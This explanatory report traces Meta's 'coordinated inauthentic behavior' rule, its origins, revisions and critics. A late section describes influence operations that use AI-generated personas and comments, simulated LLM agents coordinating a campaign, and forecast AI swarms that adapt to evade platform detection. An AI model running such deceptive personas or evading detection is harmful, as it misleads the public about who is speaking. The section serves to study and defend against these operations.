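# Nathaniel Gleicher and Meta's "coordinated inauthentic behavior" standard

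## What the rule says and how Facebook came to adopt it

Coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) is Meta's term for groups of accounts or Pages that work together to mislead people about who they are and what they are doing, with fake accounts or false identities at the center. (A Page is a public profile for an organization, business or cause.) Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and was itself called Facebook until 2021, bans CIB on its services. When its investigators find such a network, they remove all of it at once, which the industry calls a takedown, and usually publish a report. The typical target is an influence operation, a coordinated effort to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal. An example would be a government contractor running accounts for a dozen invented "local activists" in a neighboring country.

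Nathaniel Gleicher, then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, began explaining the rule publicly on the company's behalf in July 2018. An engineer and lawyer, he had earlier prosecuted cybercrime at the US Department of Justice and directed cybersecurity policy at the White House's National Security Council, according to the Aspen Institute's *Nathaniel Gleicher*. He was head of security policy by 2020 and now also leads Meta's work against fraud. Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) gives his title as Global Head of Counter Fraud, while the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's speaker page, *Nathaniel Gleicher*, lists him as Director and Global Head of Security Policy and Counter-Fraud.

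### Actors, behavior and content

A platform acting against manipulation can look at who is responsible, how the accounts operate, or what they post. The usual version of this distinction comes from *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019), by Camille François, then chief innovation officer at the network-analysis firm Graphika. The paper distinguishes manipulative actors, who run covert campaigns knowingly and with clear intent; deceptive behavior, the techniques (automated accounts, paid engagement, troll farms) that make a few people look like many; and harmful content, the posts themselves.

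One of François's examples shows how rules about content, behavior and actors require different evidence. On September 11, 2014, a set of Twitter accounts spread news of a chemical accident and toxic fumes in St. Mary Parish, Louisiana. There had been no accident, and officials soon recognized a hoax, which would have been enough to apply a rule about content. A rule about behavior would have required evidence that the accounts, which looked unconnected, were working together to imitate a local panic. A rule about actors would have required identifying the organization responsible, which the platforms and the US government took several more years to confirm.

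Actors, behavior and content overlap. In March 2019 Facebook removed 200 Pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines, citing only their use of fake accounts. François noted that later analysis found hate speech in the same network, along with pictures doctored to show politicians in wheelchairs and raise doubts about their health. She classed CIB as behavior and observed that technology companies' rules converged on behavior, while public debate in the United States focused on actors and governments focused on content.

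### From one Russian company to a general rule

Facebook developed its behavior-based standard in response to one organization, the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St. Petersburg that was behind the Louisiana hoax and also ran fake American personas around the 2016 US presidential election. Facebook told Congress in October 2017 that the IRA had posted around 80,000 pieces of content, which reached around 29 million users between January 2015 and August 2017. RUSI, a British defense think tank, cites these figures in *How Can Social Media Companies Stop the Spread of Fake News?* Before the election, platforms generally had no clear policy against such operations and no team formally responsible for preventing them, according to François and douek's *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* (2021).

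Facebook first described the problem at length in a white paper by three members of its security team, published on April 27, 2017. *Information Operations and Facebook* (Weedon, Nuland and Stamos 2017) used "information operations" for what this report calls influence operations. It singled out one component, "false amplification", which it defined as coordinated activity by inauthentic accounts with the intent of manipulating political discussion. The signs it listed included the mass creation of accounts, rapid posting of the same material in several groups, coordinated likes and comments, and "astroturf" groups, which may start with fake members and later sustain themselves with real ones. Operators did most of this work manually, and automation could not account for the actions that required language skills and some knowledge of politics in the target country.

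In their white paper, Weedon and colleagues wrote that Facebook detected false amplification from the accounts' inauthenticity and behavior, not from what they published. The central idea of the CIB rule therefore predates its name by fifteen months. They said less about who was responsible, stating only that Facebook's data did not contradict the US Director of National Intelligence, who had attributed the campaign to influence the election to Russia.

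A year later Facebook acted on a different principle. On April 3, 2018, its chief security officer, Alex Stamos, announced in *Authenticity Matters* that the company had removed 70 Facebook accounts, 65 Instagram accounts and 138 Pages "solely because they were controlled by the IRA". Of the Pages with content, 95% were in Russian, for readers in Russia and nearby countries, and the posts covered Russian culture and tourism as well as politics. Many of the deleted items came from the Federal News Agency, a Russian outlet that Facebook's security team judged to be closely tied to the IRA in technology and structure, according to a Reuters story in The Moscow Times, *Facebook Cracks Down on Russian 'Troll Factory,' Deletes Hundreds of Accounts* (2018).

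This enforcement was almost purely actor-based. Stamos justified the ban by the IRA's conduct, its repeated use of fake accounts to deceive people. But once Facebook had tied a Page to the IRA, it could remove the Page's posts whether they were about tourism or an election.

Such a rule applies only to actors that a company can identify. On July 31, 2018, Facebook removed 32 Pages and accounts without naming anyone as responsible, and it used the phrase "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for the first time. Facebook (2018) said it had the rule because it did not want people or organizations "creating networks of accounts to mislead others" about who they were or what they were doing. François and douek, citing a later interview with Stamos, report that the company planned to call the category "coordinated inauthentic activity" until it decided that CIB made a better acronym than CIA.

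In December 2018 Gleicher presented a video meant to explain the term and distinguish it from "fake news". His definition, quoted by the disinformation research group EU DisinfoLab (2021), covered Pages or people that "work together to mislead others" about their identity or activities. The visual aid was a whiteboard showing dots connected by lines. François and douek thought the video did little to clarify the policy, though they also ranked it among the most detailed descriptions any platform had offered of such a rule.

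The list of past cases that Gleicher published with the video suggests that the category was still loosely defined. It included the July removal, a ban on 20 individuals and organizations in Myanmar, and the removal of 559 Pages and 251 accounts for breaking the rules on both spam and CIB.

### The October 2019 tiers

In October 2019, Gleicher's update *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* set out three levels of violation, with different penalties and different commitments to public disclosure. By then, Facebook had taken down over 50 networks in a year, and its investigators were finding domestic groups, commercial companies and people seeking advertising clicks as well as foreign governments. Gleicher argued that the best response to someone who inflates the popularity of posts in their own country may differ from the best response to foreign interference.

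*Domestic, non-government CIB* is a campaign by people inside the country, with no government behind it, in which fake accounts are central. Facebook removes every account, Page and group directly involved, including authentic accounts, which people run openly under their own names. In 2020, for example, it removed an account belonging to the political operative Roger Stone over ties to a CIB network. Facebook normally publishes its findings in a regular CIB report. It instead announces the removal when it happens if the case directly concerns a civic event such as an election, threatens imminent harm, or involves a new technique or a significant new bad actor.

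*Foreign or government interference* covers the same conduct when it is a foreign-led effort to manipulate public debate in another country or an operation that a government runs against its own citizens. Gleicher considered the second kind especially worrying because it can combine deception with the power of a state. Facebook removes every property on its platforms connected to the operation or to the people and organizations behind it, and always announces the removal at the time of enforcement.

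*Ordinary inauthentic behavior (IB).* IB is the wider category of deceptive conduct, and CIB is its most serious form. The usual examples are spam and fake engagement for money, where the operators rely more on artificial amplification or evading enforcement than on a core of fake accounts. The penalties are milder and more varied: a warning, a temporary restriction, a lower ranking in people's feeds, or removal. Staff may impose them only under specific, internally approved protocols. Gleicher promised no announcements for this level, but a year later Gleicher's *Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) described some notable cases.

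The update also created a permanent ban under the heading "Persona Non Grata". If a CIB investigation shows that an organization exists primarily to conduct manipulation campaigns, Facebook removes the organization from its platforms entirely. The ban applies most obviously to firms that sell influence operations, which could otherwise lose one network and start on the next contract.

Gleicher wrote in the same post that Facebook takes down these operations for their behavior, not for who runs them or what they say. The tiers only partly fit that description. A network's behavior determines whether it violates the CIB rule, but the operator's identity determines how far the removal extends and when the public learns of it, and the permanent ban is a judgment about an organization. Facebook can take down a network without knowing who runs it, but it cannot apply its broadest penalty until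 it has at least established that the operator is foreign or works for a government. The CIB tiers don't cover people who coordinate openly under their own names, with no fake accounts at the core, and Facebook wrote separate rules for some networks of that type in 2021.

### How the definition has changed

Around the time of the 2019 update, Facebook gave inauthentic behavior its own section in the Community Standards, its rulebook for users. The current version, Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, comes with an undated log of earlier wordings. Shorter definitions appear in the company's threat reports, including Nimmo and Torrey's *Taking down coordinated inauthentic behavior from Russia and China* (2022) and Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026).

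| Text | What the network does | What is central | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018, Facebook | Misleads others about who its members are or what they are doing | Networks of accounts | None |
| October 2019, Gleicher | Misleads people about who its members are and what they are doing | Fake accounts | None |
| September 2022, Nimmo and Torrey | Tries to manipulate public debate, and misleads others about who its members are and what they are doing | Fake accounts | A strategic goal |
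| Undated earlier policy text, Meta | Engages in "particularly sophisticated" IB | Inauthentic accounts | Methods to evade detection or appear authentic; varied techniques in pursuit of strategic objectives; a primary aim of manipulating public debate |
| Policy text in 2026, Meta | Engages in "particularly sophisticated" IB | False identities | Methods to evade detection or appear authentic |
| August 2026 threat report, Meta | Misleads people about who its members are | False identities | None |

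The largest change is from fake accounts to false identities. A fake account misrepresents who is behind it. A false identity can also belong to a Page or an invented news brand, so the new wording could plausibly cover a network whose administrators use their real accounts to run outlets that pretend to be something else. Meta included no explanation with the change, and its cases do not yet show a difference in what it removes. The networks in the August 2026 report still depended heavily on fake accounts. One from Iran, for instance, posed as researchers, nurses and women's rights advocates to reach audiences in several African countries.

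Meta has also, less conspicuously, narrowed what the deception must be about. Until 2022 the definitions covered networks that misled people about who they were and what they were doing. The 2026 threat report mentions only deception about who they are. The policy text has narrowed too. Its list of forbidden deceptions once included those about the purpose of an entity, the popularity of content and the ownership of a Page or account. It now includes only those about the identity or origin of an audience or entity, along with evading enforcement and abusing the reporting tools.

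Rogers and Righetti (2025), in *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook*, followed these revisions and concluded that Meta's definition had narrowed, so that some activity which once counted as CIB can stay on the platform. The log supports this conclusion for the version with three further conditions, all of which a network had to meet. The current text is broader in one respect, because it no longer requires that a network aim at public debate. Read literally, it could cover a sophisticated fraud ring with false identities. Meta does not appear to use it that way, since the 2026 report deals with fraud in a separate chapter and describes its CIB cases as covert influence operations.

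Meta has also changed the clauses on interference. In 2019 they depended on whose behalf a network acted. Meta now defines foreign interference as CIB whose operators are in a different country from the audience they target. The two tests can produce different results. Meta's August 2026 report describes a network that originated in France and Spain, addressed audiences in France and several African countries, and had links to freelancers who were probably working for Russian individuals. An operator in France who addresses French readers for a Russian client is foreign under the 2019 test but domestic under the current one. Meta has removed the separate ban on government interference, which it had for a time defined as CIB attributable to a government actor. A government that uses false identities against its own citizens would still fall under the general definition.

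Meta states that it enforces the policy without regard to "content or ideology", but one clause on the same page is hard to reconcile with that. The clause covers governments that have blocked social media for a sustained period. During an attack on another state's territory, their official bodies, including embassies, may not deny that force or violence has occurred. An embassy that posts such a denial under its own name deceives nobody about who is speaking, but the clause still applies because of the speaker's identity and the post's content.

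## Gleicher's case for judging behavior instead of content

In his October 2019 update, Gleicher wrote that most of what covert networks post "isn't provably false" and would be acceptable political discourse if authentic audiences shared it. A fact-checker would find little to correct in such posts, and a moderator looking for threats or hate speech would often find nothing to remove. Gleicher objected to the deception, whether that meant hiding which organization was behind a campaign, making the campaign look more popular or trustworthy than it was, or evading enforcement.

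The deception matters because people judge a message partly by its source. A reader can learn about local opinion from ten accounts complaining about a new law if ten neighbors run them, but not if one office runs them all, even if every complaint is accurate. In September 2018 Gleicher gave PBS's *Frontline* an example from Brazil, where domestic operators had secretly coordinated a set of news organizations that looked independent.

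A rule about deception also lets the company avoid judging political claims in every country where it operates. *Frontline* asked Gleicher about a British parliamentary committee's proposal to make Facebook liable if it failed to take down bad actors' content. He replied that the last thing he wanted was for the protection of elections to restrict free speech. Fake accounts violate Facebook's terms of service whatever they post, so investigators can look for them without considering "the nature of the speech" and apply the same test to a government and its opposition.

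François and douek trace behavior-based moderation back to spam detection and say it is as old as web services themselves. A spam filter can stop a million copies of an advertisement without anyone deciding whether the product is good. Under Facebook's related rules for political advertising, an advertiser could say much the same things as a covert network, provided that readers could see who was paying. Gleicher (2019) explained in written testimony to the US House of Representatives that advertisers had to confirm their identity and label election and issue ads with the name of whoever paid. Facebook then kept the ads in a public library for seven years.

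But neutral rules do not guarantee neutral results. In *Facebook's Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, an analysis of the takedowns up to early 2020, Suiche and Basel reported complaints from Algeria, where people had been protesting weekly since February 2019. Facebook had closed the accounts of genuine protesters along with those of trolls, and Algerians abroad demonstrated outside its offices in London and Paris. Suiche and Basel did not establish that Facebook had used the CIB rule against the protesters, but they raised the possibility that manipulators could get real opponents removed by making them look fake.

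### The July 2018 takedown

The first removal that Facebook described as CIB shows why Gleicher preferred this test. On July 31, 2018, Facebook removed eight Pages, 17 profiles and seven Instagram accounts. More than 290,000 accounts followed at least one of the Pages, mainly "Aztlan Warriors", "Black Elevation", "Mindful Being" and "Resisters". The other four Pages had ten followers or fewer each, and the Instagram accounts had none. Since March 2017, the network had published over 9,500 posts, bought about 150 ads for roughly $11,000 and created about 30 events.

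One of those events forced Facebook to act before its investigation was complete. The "Resisters" Page had announced a protest in Washington for August 10 to 12 against "Unite the Right", a white supremacist rally. Unaware that the people behind "Resisters" were using false identities, administrators of five legitimate Pages had agreed to co-host the protest and had posted information about transport and meeting places. About 2,600 users were interested and more than 600 said they would attend.

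Under a content test, Facebook would have had little reason to remove anything. The sample posts included mindfulness memes, Indigenous history and a job advertisement for a part-time event coordinator. Silverman (2018), in a critical essay for Longreads, found the Pages "in many ways indistinguishable" from typical left-wing, anti-Trump ones and took this as a sign that Facebook had exaggerated the threat. The similarity also supports Gleicher's point, since any content rule strict enough to catch these Pages would have caught many sincere ones. According to Facebook's *July 31 Press Call Transcript* (2018), Gleicher declined to characterize the content when a Reuters reporter asked whether all the events opposed the right. He left that analysis to the Atlantic Council, a think tank that had received the material.

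A test based on who ran the accounts would have left the case undecided. An IRA account had been an administrator of the "Resisters" Page, but only for seven minutes. Some of the techniques resembled the IRA's, but they were publicly known and others could have copied them. Facebook found none of the Russian internet addresses that earlier IRA accounts had sometimes used. Senator Mark Warner blamed the Kremlin the same day, but Stamos would not name any group or country and told reporters that attribution was "not necessary for us to actually find and stop this behavior".

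A behavior test gave Facebook grounds to act because its investigators had concluded that the profiles behind the Pages were inauthentic and that their operators had tried hard to stay hidden. The operators used internet phone services and virtual private networks, which conceal a user's location, and they paid third parties to place their ads. These methods do not prove deception by themselves, since many honest people use virtual private networks. Facebook's case depended on the finding that the administrators were not who they claimed to be, and the company published little of the evidence for it.

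Knowledge of a suspected operator, the IRA, still helped Facebook find the network. Its investigators were following up on thousands of leads, many from the earlier IRA investigation, when they noticed that a disabled IRA account had shared an event from the "Resisters" Page. They then used the network's behavior to decide whether it had broken the rule.

The takedown also hurt people who had deceived nobody. Facebook deleted the Washington event and contacted its five co-hosts. Silverman quotes one of them telling The Washington Post that the decision was "really disheartening." The rule allowed them to announce the same protest under their own names, but they had ten days to rebuild the audience they had lost because of someone else's deception.

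### Evidence from later networks

By May 2021, Facebook's set of cases had grown to over 150 covert operations removed since 2017, according to its *Threat Report*. That announcement accompanied *The State of Influence Operations 2017–2020*, Facebook's review of its CIB enforcement. The operations came from more than 50 countries, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021). Governments, companies, politicians, and conspiracy and fringe political groups ran them.

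Two patterns in the 2021 review make content a poor signal. Both foreign and domestic campaigns imitated authentic voices, so their posts resembled the debate around them. They also drew real people into spreading their material, as the "Resisters" administrators had done. The same post could come from both a fake account and a sincere supporter, and a rule based on content would have to treat both alike.

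Recent cases fit the same description. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a campaign by ANO Dialog, an organization that the Moscow city government founded in 2019. The campaign promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential representative, to improve his image among Americans. The network in France and Spain first ran patriotic ads with no political message, which avoided Meta's rules on political advertising. Once it had a real audience, it added political posts to their feeds.

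These cases show that covert operations often use acceptable content. They can't show how often, because Meta's sample includes only the operations it found, and its methods are more likely to detect those that use fake accounts and hidden coordination.

### Penalties that depend on the operator

Meta's removals are broader for foreign and government operators, which seems to conflict with Gleicher's claim to disregard who is responsible. One defense is that criminal law also separates the offense from the sentence. The elements of fraud are the same for every defendant, but a judge may impose a longer sentence on an official who abused a public office.

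The analogy fits government operations well, since a state that deceives its own citizens can also arrest them. Gleicher offered no comparable reason for foreign operators, beyond calling their campaigns "particularly egregious". A possible reason is that a domestic network usually includes citizens with a legitimate part in the debate, and a company should hesitate before removing everything they own. A foreign operator posing as one of those citizens has a weaker claim to keep their accounts.

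Gleicher's claim is most accurate for a network's first offense, because the distinction is harder to maintain when a network returns. In its *Q4 2024 Adversarial Threat Report*, Meta said it continuously removed accounts and Pages connected to networks it had already taken down. In 2026 it used its procedures for repeat offenders against several clusters linked to the Social Design Agency, a Russian company behind the long-running Doppelganger operation. Those clusters were inauthentic, so Meta could probably have removed them anyway. But when a connection to an earlier network is enough for removal, investigators are asking who runs an account. Past deception still justifies the ban, as it did when Facebook expelled the IRA in April 2018, but the ban extends to new accounts because of who runs them.

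### Purpose and the reading of posts

Facebook's *February 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) raises a different difficulty. It defined CIB as coordinated efforts "to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal", with fake accounts at the center. An investigator can hardly tell that a network is addressing public debate without reading some of its posts, and identifying a strategic goal means judging motive. Yet in July 2018 Stamos had said that Facebook lacked the intelligence sources to assess states' political motivations and should not comment on them.

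Parties, unions, charities and advertisers all try to shift public debate for strategic reasons. Silverman had raised a similar objection to Facebook's 2017 definition of false amplification. He argued that hashtag campaigns, ads and well-organized online communities manipulate political discussion all the time, and he could not see how Facebook distinguished these from false amplification.

Facebook's best answer is the definition's condition about fake accounts. If a union asks its members to flood a minister's Page with comments, it has a strategic goal but uses no false identities, so the definition does not cover it. The words about public debate separate political operations from, say, a ring selling counterfeit shoes, which may use just as many fake accounts. To tell them apart, an investigator must identify what the posts are about, but need not decide whether they are true or which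 side they favor.

This answer preserves most of Gleicher's argument but narrows it. Under the 2021 wording, the subject of the posts helped determine whether Facebook treated a network as CIB or as ordinary inauthentic behavior, which carried milder penalties. Gleicher can therefore defend the claim that the standard is neutral between viewpoints, but not the broader claim that it ignores content.

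Ignoring purpose altogether would have its own drawbacks. The Carnegie Endowment's *Challenges of Countering Influence Operations* (2020) criticized platforms for enforcing their rules piecemeal, and questioned whether their staff understood that campaigns "are more than the individual behaviors that compose them". François likewise thought effective remedies would have to address actors, behavior and content together, because disinformation campaigns often combine all three. Knowing that 40 accounts are fake is enough for an investigator to remove them, but knowing what they were for helps in anticipating what the operator will do next.

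### When AI writes the posts

Gleicher made his case when people still wrote most of these posts, but he told *Frontline* in 2018 that his team was preparing for deepfakes (manipulated video, photographs or audio that appear genuine). He said automated detection would never be a complete solution.

AI-generated faces came into wide use first. More than two-thirds of the operations that Meta removed in 2022 used them as profile pictures, according to NPR's *AI-generated fake faces have become a hallmark of online influence operations*. Because the faces don't belong to real people, nobody can complain that their photo was stolen. Ben Nimmo, then Meta's head of global threat intelligence, thought the tactic often backfired, because trained investigators had learned to spot the strange ears and eerily aligned eyes, which gave them another reason to examine an account. Better image generators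 can remove the flaws those investigators relied on.

Influence operations have since started using AI for the rest of their work. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network in Pakistan that used it to write in several languages for a domestic audience. By August 2026, Meta could identify generative AI in every CIB network it reported. One Russian network gave its invented people matching photographs, videos, biographies and research articles. A commercial operation in Israel, with 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts, used an AI service to write comments tailored to individual posts.

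Meta maintained in August 2026 that behavioral detection still worked, however convincing the content had become. It reported finding the period's networks through behavioral signals, technical indicators and analysis of the links between accounts. The Israeli case suggests why behavioral detection might still work. Facebook's 2017 white paper listed the repeated posting of identical material as a sign of false amplification. An AI service removes that sign by making each comment different, but it does not hide that clusters of accounts keep promoting the same few Pages and profiles.

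Fluent machine-written text also strengthens Gleicher's objection to content tests, since clumsy language no longer gives a foreign operator away. But Meta's evidence for behavioral detection comes from networks it detected. The report cannot include networks Meta missed, so readers cannot tell from it what share Meta catches.

Meta was more cautious about AI agents, which can plan, carry out tasks in several steps and adjust to feedback without a person directing each step. It called them a "qualitative shift" that it had to prepare its defenses for. It had not yet seen attackers use them on a large scale, and it expected defenders to have a real but probably temporary advantage.

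Simulations give some idea of what such agents might do. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando and colleagues (2025) placed AI agents running an influence campaign among others that behaved like ordinary users. In some runs the campaign agents had only a common goal. In others they also knew who their teammates were, or discussed and voted on a strategy. When the campaign agents were more tightly organized, they formed denser networks, repeated more similar narratives and amplified one another's posts more synchronously. Just telling them who their teammates were produced almost as much coordination as collective planning.

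This result is alarming for platforms because an operator may not need to script a campaign at all. It is also useful, because agents that work toward a shared goal can still leave the kinds of patterns investigators look for. Detection is harder when the operator tells the agents to avoid those patterns by varying their timing, spreading out their targets and rarely interacting with one another.

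In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) warn of that kind of adversary: groups of AI-controlled personas that coordinate covertly, infiltrate communities and adapt to avoid detection. Their article is a forecast and does not measure how often existing systems would fail. They recommend continuous monitoring for swarms, simulations to test defenses before elections and stronger ways to establish where content comes from.

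Gleicher's moral argument applies unchanged to a swarm. A thousand invented citizens mislead their readers about who is speaking, whether a person or a machine writes their posts. Agents threaten the practical half of the argument, the assumption that investigators can find the deception by watching how accounts behave. If behavioral traces become too faint, platforms will probably rely more on proof of identity, as Facebook already does for political advertisers. Extending such checks to ordinary users would burden people who have good reasons not to use their legal names. Silverman recalls that Facebook once wrongly blocked the novelist Salman Rushdie for not using his legal first name, Ahmed.

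## The criticism that the standard is opaque

A viewpoint-neutral rule reassures people only if they can check how the company applies it. In Slate's *What is coordinated inauthentic behavior on social media?* (2020), the legal scholar evelyn douek argued that they could not. Representative Adam Schiff had just praised Facebook, Twitter and Google for their work against CIB as if it were an established technical category, but Facebook had invented the phrase only two years earlier and, in douek's view, no one really knew what it meant.

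douek's main point was that coordination and authenticity are "matters of degree". During Michael Bloomberg's brief presidential campaign, employees tweeted identical messages and influencers posted memes for money, and the platforms scrambled to decide what to do. A company has to draw a line somewhere between that and a troll farm. To find that line, douek said, outsiders would need to know how many accounts make a network, whether an account is fake if its owner misstates a name, a location or a financial tie, and how an investigator distinguishes a grassroots movement from a planned operation.

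Meta's current definition leaves these questions open, since it relies on the phrase "particularly sophisticated" and gives no numbers. Published cases show that size alone doesn't decide the matter. In an August 2026 report, Meta classed a Russian network of just six Facebook accounts and four Pages as CIB, while it described about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, in the chapter on fraud. But readers can't locate the lower limit without also seeing cases that fell just short of it.

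Platforms usually reply that publishing their standards in more detail would help people evade them. This argument has some merit for numerical thresholds. If Facebook announced that five linked accounts made a network, an operator could stop at four. The argument is weaker against explaining what makes an account fake. Operators might find a loophole in the explanation, but honest campaigners would also learn what they may do. Facebook could explain this without disclosing the technical signals its investigators use, which are probably more useful to someone trying to evade detection.

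douek accepted that openness might help some bad actors but thought the platforms had struck the wrong balance. If a company defines the offense only as it goes along, nobody can rule out that politics influenced the result. She also suspected that leaving the definition to platforms let them treat CIB as peripheral to their products, when the remedy might be to change how their algorithms amplify posts. Scholars still make this argument. Giglietto, in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, summarizes a 2025 article by Hurcombe which contends that Meta's use of the term shifts responsibility to outsiders and away from the design of its services.

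Gleicher engaged with his critics. He explained on Twitter why Facebook had not treated a prank on a Trump rally or a group of Pages promoting the Daily Wire as CIB, and douek welcomed the explanations. In July 2021 he debated the term with her and the journalist Quinta Jurecic on the Lawfare Podcast episode *Coordinating Inauthentic Behavior With Facebook's Head of Security Policy* (Patja, Douek and colleagues 2021). Explanations of single cases are useful, but they come after the decision, and people planning a campaign need to know the rule beforehand.

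### How the label determines what the public learns

Three months after the podcast, François and douek published their study of how platforms disclose influence operations. They were concerned mainly with how much more the public learns about networks on one side of the line than on the other, and less with where the line should fall.

Suppose Facebook finds 300 fake accounts that post both diet-pill advertisements and attacks on a provincial governor. The network may violate the rules on spam and CIB, and perhaps the one on harassment too, so Facebook has to choose which rule to remove it under. If it chooses CIB, it publishes the number of accounts, their origin and their target, often with sample posts, and it may give the underlying data to outside researchers. If it chooses spam, it adds 300 to a large total in a separate report, and nobody outside can tell from that total that the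 network targeted the governor.

This gives a company reasons to mislabel a network, either as spam to avoid awkward questions or as CIB to look vigilant. Around the 2020 US election, platforms won praise for finding more operations and finding them sooner. François and douek pointed out that outsiders did not know how many operations existed, or whether the companies had simply begun to apply the label more often. Mislabeling can also be accidental, as when an automated spam filter deletes a network before the CIB investigators notice it.

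François and douek compared the disclosures of four companies, using counts from Disinfodex, a public database of such announcements.

| Company | Operations covered | What it published | Campaigns disclosed by August 31, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | CIB, foreign or domestic | A monthly report describing each network, with data for selected researchers | 157 |
| Google | "Coordinated influence operation campaigns", never precisely defined | A sentence or two on each campaign | 65 |
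| Twitter | Only operations it could reliably tie to a state | A public archive of accounts and posts | 38 |
| Reddit | "Content manipulation", loosely described | Occasional highlights in its security reports | 3 |

The totals don't reliably show how much manipulation each service hosted, because each company counted something different. Facebook's total is the highest partly because its category included domestic groups with no link to a state. Facebook promised that its monthly reports would cover every network it removed under the CIB policy, but no one outside the company could verify that they did.

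The Chinese operation Spamouflage shows how a platform's choice of category can affect what the platform discloses. Researchers named the operation for its spam-like methods, such as creating accounts in bulk and posting large amounts of low-quality material. Independent researchers exposed it repeatedly, and several platforms removed parts of it. Google listed its removals in its bulletins, including 186 YouTube channels that mostly carried non-political spam. Twitter put data on the network in its archive of state-linked operations, although researchers had not agreed that a state was responsible. Facebook's CIB reports did not mention the network.

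Facebook may have had a good reason for the omission, since a network that posts mostly junk is easy to classify as spam. But Facebook did not explain it, so François and douek could only infer that Spamouflage had not met the CIB threshold. Meta later reported the operation as CIB, and its August 2023 threat report called it "the largest known cross-platform covert influence operation in the world" (quoted in Nextgov's *Meta report spotlights ‘largest known’ foreign influence effort across social media platforms*, 2023).

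In September 2020 The Washington Post reported that an affiliate of Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organization, was paying teenagers in Phoenix to post identical political messages, including false claims about COVID-19 and electoral fraud. CNetS's *Evidence of a coordinated network amplifying inauthentic narratives* (2020) recounts that Facebook and Twitter both suspended accounts. But only Facebook included the campaign in its regular disclosures. Twitter's archive excluded it because no state was involved, and Google's bulletins did not mention it.

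The case also illustrates douek's point about degree. Campaigns routinely enlist supporters in coordinated efforts on social media, as the researcher Shannon McGregor observed in *What Even Is ‘Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior’ on Platforms?* (McGregor 2020). The case also shows why voluntary disclosure is fragile, since critics asked Facebook and Twitter why they had not acted sooner, while Google, which did not disclose whether it had investigated, escaped criticism.

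Facebook did try to describe some of the cases that fell just below the threshold, which outsiders needed to see. Gleicher's October 2020 report on ordinary inauthentic behavior was supposed to begin a series and explain the "gray areas" between acceptable and deceptive conduct. A year later, François and douek found that Facebook had published no second report.

Their evidence shows that a company could choose labels to suit its interests, but not that Facebook did. The same operators may behave differently on different services, and companies investigate at different times with different priorities. Facebook also published cases that a company trying to avoid trouble would have withheld, including the Turning Point campaign and a network that targeted Mali and the Central African Republic and was run by people associated with the French military.

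Politico revealed that while the French network was active, the French government had been emailing Facebook evidence of a Russian campaign in Africa. Platforms' reports on government takedown requests typically cover only formal legal orders, so they would omit removals prompted by such tips. Platforms often credit outside sources in their disclosures, but a government can still use an informal tip against a rival without the public learning of it.

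### Networks that waited for action

Facebook has to investigate a network before it can label it. Sophie Zhang, a data scientist there for nearly three years, gave an insider's account of how the company decided what to investigate. She had searched for fake engagement aimed at political targets in her spare time, with her managers' knowledge. When Facebook fired her in 2020, she posted a long memo on its internal forum. ETCentric's *Ex-Facebook Scientist Reveals Slow Action on Fake Accounts* (2020) summarizes the memo's main findings, which were that leaders and parties in Honduras and Azerbaijan had used fake accounts to shift public opinion, and that there were signs of similar campaigns in Bolivia, Brazil, Ecuador, India, Spain and Ukraine.

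The best-documented delay was in Honduras, where Zhang found what she called a troll farm, run quite openly by an employee of the country's president. She told the Associated Press that colleagues agreed it was bad but could not agree whose job it was to deal with it (Ortutay, 2021, *Facebook whistleblower*). She later told a British parliamentary committee that Facebook took nine months to begin investigating and eleven and a half to remove the campaign (Storyfa, *Facebook failed to agree on importance of Honduran political manipulation*).

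Her explanation was that Facebook acted in small countries mainly when outsiders complained. Most takedowns there began with tips from opposition parties, nongovernmental organizations, journalists or intelligence agencies, and nobody outside the company was complaining about Honduras. If she was right, Facebook was least likely to remove networks in the places with the least outside scrutiny. Readers could not see this pattern in Facebook's public reports, which covered networks it had removed but not those still awaiting a decision.

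Facebook replied that it fundamentally disagreed with how Zhang described its priorities. It had specialized teams and had removed more than 150 CIB networks, about half of them domestic networks in Latin America, the Middle East, North Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Those removals are good evidence that it didn't care only about Americans or foreign interference. They don't explain the delay in Honduras, though, and Ortutay noted that Facebook had not disputed the facts of Zhang's story. Zhang compared the reply to that of a spouse who is asked whether the dishes are clean and answers that clean dishes are always a priority.

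Colleagues had told Zhang more directly that even a rich company needs time to hire and train investigators. She believed this for a while, but later concluded that a company serious about the problem would have tried harder to keep them. As one employee of a large organization, she could not see every reason for a decision, but her account is much more specific than Facebook's reply. A company with limited staff has to put some countries first, but it could publish how it chooses them.

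### What Facebook did disclose

Facebook's reports were unusually detailed for content moderation, with information of a kind that a spam total doesn't contain. The *July 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) gave the month's totals, including 798 Facebook accounts and 669 Pages, and then described each network. It reported, for instance, that a network in Romania had used 35 Facebook accounts, three Pages and 88 Instagram accounts to address Americans, and that Facebook had found it while looking for CIB ahead of the US election.

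Outsiders used this information. *Hoodwinked* (Colliver, Maharasingam-Shah and King, 2020) analyzed two years of Facebook's reports to assess the scale of CIB and what the company had earned from it. Brookings' *How disinformation evolved in 2020* counted 147 operations that Facebook and Twitter had announced between 2018 and 2020 and traced how the operators' methods changed. One campaign linked to Yevgeny Prigozhin, the Russian businessman behind the IRA, had moved from Pages posing as news outlets to an outlet with branded merchandise and a daily podcast.

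Facebook also gave some research groups, including Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, access to certain Pages before removing them, and the groups then published their own analyses. This allowed some independent checking, but Facebook chose who could do it, and François and douek found that platforms had not explained how they selected their partners.

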